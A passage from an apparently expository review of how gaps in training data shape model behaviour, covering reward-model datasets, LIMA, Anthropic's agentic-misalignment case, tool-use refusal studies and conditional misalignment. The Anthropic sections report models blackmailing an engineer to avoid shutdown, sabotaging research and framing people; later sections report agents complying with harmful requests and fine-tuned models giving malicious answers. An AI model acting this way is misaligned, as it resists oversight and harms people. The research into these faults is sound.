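| Math-Step-DPO, 10,000 maths pairs | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team data | 44.8 | 41.9 |

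Reward models trained on general mixtures did better on average than those trained on datasets about one subject. The model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data ranked only 41.9% of the human-preference pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so it had learned preferences that were wrong for ordinary requests. The model trained on Chatbot Arena data had the best result on the test from the same website but a poor average, as one would expect if coverage of the target matters more than breadth.

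The model trained on the combined dataset, which was the broadest and largest, scored half a point below the model trained on the best single mixture. Combining datasets brings together conflicting labels and, as the audits found, many repeated prompts. The datasets differ in size, labels and responses as well as prompts, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of any one of these.

The benefit of more curated data also depends on the test. The second-generation Skywork Llama model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for an earlier Skywork model of the same size trained on about 80,000 pairs. On RMGAP, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose only from 64.7% to 68.0%. The scales are not directly comparable, but most of the prompt-dependent errors evidently remained.

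### Where volume helped in WorldPM

In WorldPM, a 2025 project that trained on about 15 million preference pairs, Liu and colleagues found that results improved with scale for objective preferences, where one answer is verifiably better, but not for subjective ones. People can disagree about tone or level of detail without either being wrong, so more labels may add disagreement instead of making the right answer clearer. Labels about whether a calculation is correct should conflict less often.

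Wang and colleagues tested whether WorldPM is a useful starting point for training other reward models. They trained two reward models on the same 82,000 preference pairs, one starting from WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter model and the other from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The one that started from WorldPM did better early in training, but the other overtook it and finished with 95.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 94.1.

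Both models scored 98.4 on the benchmark's reasoning questions, so the extra 15 million pairs brought no lasting advantage even on these more objective questions. But scores that high leave little room for an advantage to show. Liu and colleagues found that improvements on RewardBench above about 80 often failed to carry over to other benchmarks, so a harder test might have separated the two models.

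### HelpSteer3-Preference and the missing comparison

HelpSteer3-Preference was designed to cover a range of domains and languages. According to Wang and colleagues, it has about 40,000 pairs of responses to general, science and technology, coding and multilingual prompts. Annotators graded each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with 0 for responses of similar quality. Removing the pairs graded 0 leaves about 36,000.

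In the comparison of public datasets, training on HelpSteer3 gave an average score of 68.2, compared with 63.6 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series. HelpSteer3's wider range may have helped, but HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, so size could also explain the gap. In the cross-dataset tests, HelpSteer3 had no consistent advantage. The Llama model trained on it transferred to UltraFeedback better than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful, but the Qwen model transferred worse. Those test sets may not measure the benefit of HelpSteer3's coverage of languages and code, and it had the fewest training pairs of the three helpfulness datasets.

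Neither comparison isolates the effect of including more domains and languages. A direct test would train one reward model on, say, 10,000 general pairs from HelpSteer3 and another on 10,000 pairs spread over all four domains. It would need separate results for each domain, because a gain on code could offset a loss on general requests in an average.

None of these studies includes a large reward-model experiment that varies only the range of prompts. Hou and colleagues changed the number of maths questions but not the range of subjects, and Song and colleagues trained assistants instead of reward models. Li, Wu and colleagues came closer by adding examples for missing features, but their reward-model dataset could also get larger as coverage rose.

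The missing experiment would train several reward models on the same number of preference pairs, for example 100,000 each, drawn from 5, 50 or 500 kinds of request. The same models would write all the responses, and the same judges would label them with equal care. The test would include new prompts of familiar kinds and kinds of request that no reward model had seen. Repeating the comparison with a million pairs each would show whether more data can make up for a narrow range of requests. Equal label accuracy would be the hardest condition to meet, so some pairs from every kind of request would need a second, independent check.

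## Cases in which missing kinds of prompts left a behaviour untrained

Without such an experiment, developers mostly learn which prompts their data lack when a model misbehaves. Someone notices a fault, finds that the training data contain no prompts of the kind that triggers it, and adds some. If the fault then disappears and little else has changed, the gap was a plausible cause. Finding a gap without filling it is much weaker evidence, because every dataset lacks thousands of kinds of prompt and models handle most of them adequately.

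### Thirty conversations added to LIMA

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples consisted of one prompt and one response. Zhou and colleagues tested the model in ten live multi-turn conversations. It could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of the conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges.

They then assembled 30 conversations, ten of their own and twenty edited from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They added these to the original examples, started again from the pretrained model, fine-tuned it on all 1,030 examples, and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts.

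| Grade of reply | Trained on 1,000 single exchanges | Trained with 30 conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 19 (45.2%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Acceptable | 8 | 10 |
| Failed | 15 | 1 |
| All replies | 42 | 46 |

The new model did better in seven of the ten conversations and equally well in the other three. The thirty examples enlarged the dataset by only 3%, so volume is an unlikely explanation, especially as sixteen times as many Stack Exchange questions had not improved a smaller model. Adding 30 single exchanges instead would have settled whether volume mattered, but Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test. Ten conversations is a small sample, and one bad reply can spoil the ones after it, but a fall from fifteen failures to one is hard to explain by luck.

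Early versions of LIMA also often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, for example by listing the sections it should have. Zhou and colleagues added just six examples with such requirements, including a product page with set headings. Afterwards the model could write a marketing plan with the requested sections, although the training data contained no marketing plans. They tried only a few questions and gave no scores.

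The conversations fit Zhou and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, and a gap of this kind takes little work to fill once somebody notices it. Gaps in safety may be harder to fill. LIMA's training set included 13 harmful or toxic requests with responses that declined at least part of the request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. No model was trained without the 13 examples, so their contribution is unknown.

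### Safety training without tools at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own then-newest Claude 4 family, sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training.

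They considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left out this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about rogue AI. They now think the gap in safety training was largely the cause. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for teaching the model to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use.

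As indirect evidence against the other two explanations, they cite later experiments in which misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning. But those runs used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they could hardly show whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had caused the misconduct. A better clue is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had become tied to familiar settings.

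The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They measured how often it misbehaved in three simulated tasks that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Prompts added | Responses added | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, 30 million tokens | Ordinary responses that avoid the misconduct | 15% |
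| Dilemmas like the tests, about 29 million tokens | Responses that also explain the values behind the choice | about 3% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, about 85 million tokens | The same kind of explained response | about 1% |
| Users asking for advice, 3 million tokens | Careful advice that follows Claude's constitution | about 1% |

The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave.

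Prompts that closely resembled the tests did surprisingly little by themselves to reduce misbehaviour. The AI passed up the chance to misbehave in all of the first dataset's roughly 10,000 transcripts, yet training on them lowered the rate by only seven points, to 15%. To produce the explained responses, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and work openly within the rules, then removed the instruction before training. The prompts were of the same kind, so the further fall to about 3% came mainly from the responses. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

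### Advice that transferred to agents

The most puzzling part of the case is the advice dialogues, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. They involve no tools, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. In one dialogue, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision about the limit to the people responsible for the grid.

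More chat data, in the form of advice dialogues, corrected Claude's misbehaviour, so the lack of tool use in its safety data was probably not the only cause. The dialogues gave Claude practice in weighing a goal against rules and oversight, which the older chat data may have lacked. The important gap may therefore have been in the problems the data covered rather than in its format.

Kutasov and colleagues also left out steps when making the advice data to see which ones mattered. Normally, Claude drafts and revises a prompt, then writes a response after being told to follow the constitution. It is then given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the response. When the prompts weren't revised, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. The rate was 19% without the final rewrite of the responses, almost as high as with no extra training.

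Better responses therefore account for most of the gain. The range of prompts may still have mattered, because no version of the dataset had a narrow range. The revision mainly made prompts more natural, for instance by cutting background that a real user would leave out. To test range, researchers would pair equally careful responses with a narrow set of advice prompts, such as prompts only about copyright disputes.

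Some evidence suggests that the advice data also helped beyond the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misconduct among the experimental models. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to avoid filling a gap in the training data with copies of the test that revealed it.

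In another experiment, the team achieved a large improvement without adding prompts. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. If several quite different kinds of data can repair a fault, a successful repair does not show which kind was missing.

### Tools that the model never needed

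One of Anthropic's experiments comes much closer to varying only the prompts. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model underlying Claude Sonnet 4, then trained it with reinforcement learning on different mixtures of safety tasks. The basic tasks covered many topics, but most were harmful requests or attempts to talk the model out of its rules, with little or no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model).

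For the broader mixtures, they added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to the same user messages. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a person, so these tasks still differed a good deal from the tests. Because this was reinforcement learning, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' work on constraints, the new prompts did not introduce another writer's answers.

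Misconduct on the simulated tasks fell faster when training included the broader versions. The size of the benefit is unclear. Kutasov and colleagues call it substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results, but give no figures. The second description is probably safer, since it accompanies the data.

The experiment also changed both the form of the task and its difficulty. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable, which made the task harder to judge. Adding tool descriptions alone might have had a smaller effect, or none. The users' requests stayed the same, so this is still the best evidence in the case that a wider range of prompts improved Claude's conduct, but it supports a smaller effect than the fall from 22% to about 1% would suggest.

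### Refusing in chat and complying as an agent

Other companies' models also behave differently once they have tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) tested one underlying model on the same 400 harmful requests in two formats. The model refused 58% of them in an ordinary chat format, but only 3% when the input also contained an agent's role, instructions for using tools and a list of tools. The added text must have caused the difference.

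A lack of safety training with tools could explain why that text has such an effect, but *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, suggests two other explanations. The harmful request may become less prominent as tool results pile up, and the model may concentrate on reporting what the tools found. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals, without any new training.

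The evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models and found that the internal signal behind refusals in chat was weaker in four of them when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models.

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the suspected gap. They invented sequences of actions that someone might use to cause harm, such as searching for information and then sending messages, and turned them into harmful requests for an agent with simulated tools. A language model wrote refusals to these requests. Other requests used the same sequences for legitimate purposes, and the training data showed an agent carrying them out. With some examples from existing tool-use datasets, the collection contained 18,749 examples.

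They fine-tuned three open models and tested them on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 similar but harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | Harmful tasks refused, after | Harmless tasks refused, before | Harmless tasks refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

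The team then retrained Qwen without parts of the data. Leaving out the harmful requests and their refusals removed most of the added safety, so practice with tools was not enough on its own. When the team left out the harmless requests they had written, the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%, and it refused more of them.

The training requests were quite close to the test requests, since both were explicit harmful tasks for an agent with simulated tools, so the results do not show how the models would handle less obvious harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also did not compare their data with the same number of refusals in ordinary chat. If chat refusals had worked equally well, the problem would have been too few refusals in general.

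*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) suggests that training on chat refusals can sometimes be enough to stop a model from fetching a web page to help with a harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with answers, none of which involved tools. They then tested the models on different harmful requests.

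Three models fetched the page for a smaller share of harmful requests, with drops of 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, and still fetched it for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four results are hard to interpret because the training damaged ordinary tool use. Two of those models stopped fetching pages for harmless requests altogether, and another kept repeating the same tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues call this a pilot because they trained each model only once.

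The model with the repeated tokens was Qwen2.5 7B, one of the three that AgentAlign had improved. Training it on data with tools raised refusals and improved its performance on harmless tasks, whereas training it on chat refusals broke its tool use. This favours including prompts with tools, but one dataset had over a hundred times as many examples as the other. A fairer comparison would use the same number of refusals in each format and the same amount of practice on harmless tool tasks.

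### Chat training that left a fault behind

When researchers create a fault themselves, they know which data it came from. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programming tasks whose responses contained security flaws the user had not asked for. Earlier work had shown that such training can make a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers added ordinary, benign chat data to see whether it would prevent this.

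Mixing chat data into the insecure code seemed to correct the models' behaviour on eight open-ended questions. Even with 90% insecure code and 10% chat in the mixture, GPT-4o gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of text in Python, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was at most 2.1% without that system prompt and 43.3% with it. The chat data had not corrected the models' behaviour on prompts that resembled the faulty training data.

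Training on chat after the insecure code worked much better than training on both together. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no malicious answers to the plain questions. With the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of its answers were malicious, or about ten in 2,400 (100 answers to each question from each of three training runs). Dubiński and colleagues rightly point out that some of the fault remained, but general chat examples had removed most of it, even on code-like prompts.

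The order of training may explain the contrast. A model that trains on both kinds of data together can fit them by behaving badly with code and well in chat. Once the insecure code is no longer in the training data, training stops rewarding the bad behaviour in any context. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also did not add good answers to coding-style prompts, which would have shown whether those prompts were what the training data lacked.

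Another of their experiments shows that corrective data can closely resemble the faulty data without fully correcting its effects. They trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe, so none of the safe examples involved fish. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to plain questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a nautical theme. For a question about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious.

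### Looking for gaps before training

Retraining a model to find out what its data lacked is expensive. In *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose GoalCover, a tool that looks for gaps before training. The developer starts with a general goal, such as answering medical questions. A language model asks the developer for details, such as which specialties matter and what warnings the answers need, and then divides the goal into separate abilities.

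Another model reads each of the N training examples and gives it a score A between 0 and 1 for each ability s, with a written reason. The dataset's score for that ability is the average:

Ā(s) = Σ A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s) / N

If the average falls below a threshold, a model reads the reasons for the low scores, describes what is missing and suggests new examples.

To validate the scores, the researchers removed examples containing certain keywords from datasets of legal summaries, programming tasks and medical questions. This should lower the score for the ability that matches the keywords and leave the other scores about the same.

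| Examples removed | Ability that should suffer | Score before | Score after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that mention money | Preserving sums of money | 0.577 | 0.400 | −31% |
| Bills about health | Healthcare terms | 0.232 | 0.022 | −91% |
| Machine-learning code | Machine-learning libraries | 0.090 | 0.076 | −16% |
| Web code | Web frameworks | 0.141 | 0.128 | −9% |
| Heart questions | Cardiology | 0.068 | 0.050 | −26% |
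| Drug questions | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 | −19% |

The ability expected to suffer was the most affected in all six cases. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that it fell by 25.6% on average, compared with 2.1% for the other abilities, although the six falls in their published results average about 32%. Several of the falls are tiny in absolute terms, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from any single medical result.

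This validation shows that the tool can detect when a topic disappears from the data. The researchers did not train models on the reduced datasets, so the validation does not show that a low score predicts a failure. They also chose the abilities themselves, so the test did not cover the interview with the developer.

A low average can also be misleading because it depends on the proportion of relevant examples, not their number. Removing the bills that mention money raised the score for healthcare terms by 21%, though it added no bills about health. LIMA's 30 conversations among 1,030 examples would score about 0.03 for conversation if each conversation scored 1 and everything else 0. The tool would then report a serious gap even though those 30 conversations had just filled it. It would be useful to also count the examples that score highly.

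Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested whether the scores help choose training data. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 14B to summarise government reports for investors, and a language model graded the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Examples | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.21 |
| Unfiltered reports | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Reports that scored well for the goal | 4,375 | 4.12 |
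| Synthetic examples written to fill gaps | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Synthetic examples and unfiltered reports | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Synthetic examples and reports that scored well | 6,584 | 4.20 |

Filtering only removes examples, so the rise from 3.77 to 4.12 cannot have come from filling a gap. The more relevant comparison, between the filtered reports with and without the synthetic examples, shows a gain of only 0.08.

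The grades for ten kinds of report make even that gain doubtful. Adding the synthetic examples to the filtered reports raised the grade for one kind, left three unchanged and lowered six. The model trained on filtered reports alone also scored above 4.20 on all ten kinds, yet its overall grade is 4.12. These grades are consistent only if it scored much lower on test reports outside the ten kinds.

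Methods that start from a list of abilities also miss any ability that nobody thought to list. A dataset of refusals written entirely in English could score perfectly for "refuses dangerous requests" unless the developer listed other languages separately, and so could chat-only safety data if nobody listed tool use.

Testing a model's behaviour can reveal some gaps that nobody listed. Sending the same requests with and without tools, as in *Tool Specifications Matter*, is a simple check that needs no access to the training data. A broader approach is to invent many situations and look for bad conduct. Anthropic did this in summer 2026 in a follow-up to its blackmail study, using an automated auditing tool and manual review. It had already reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but still found concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments.
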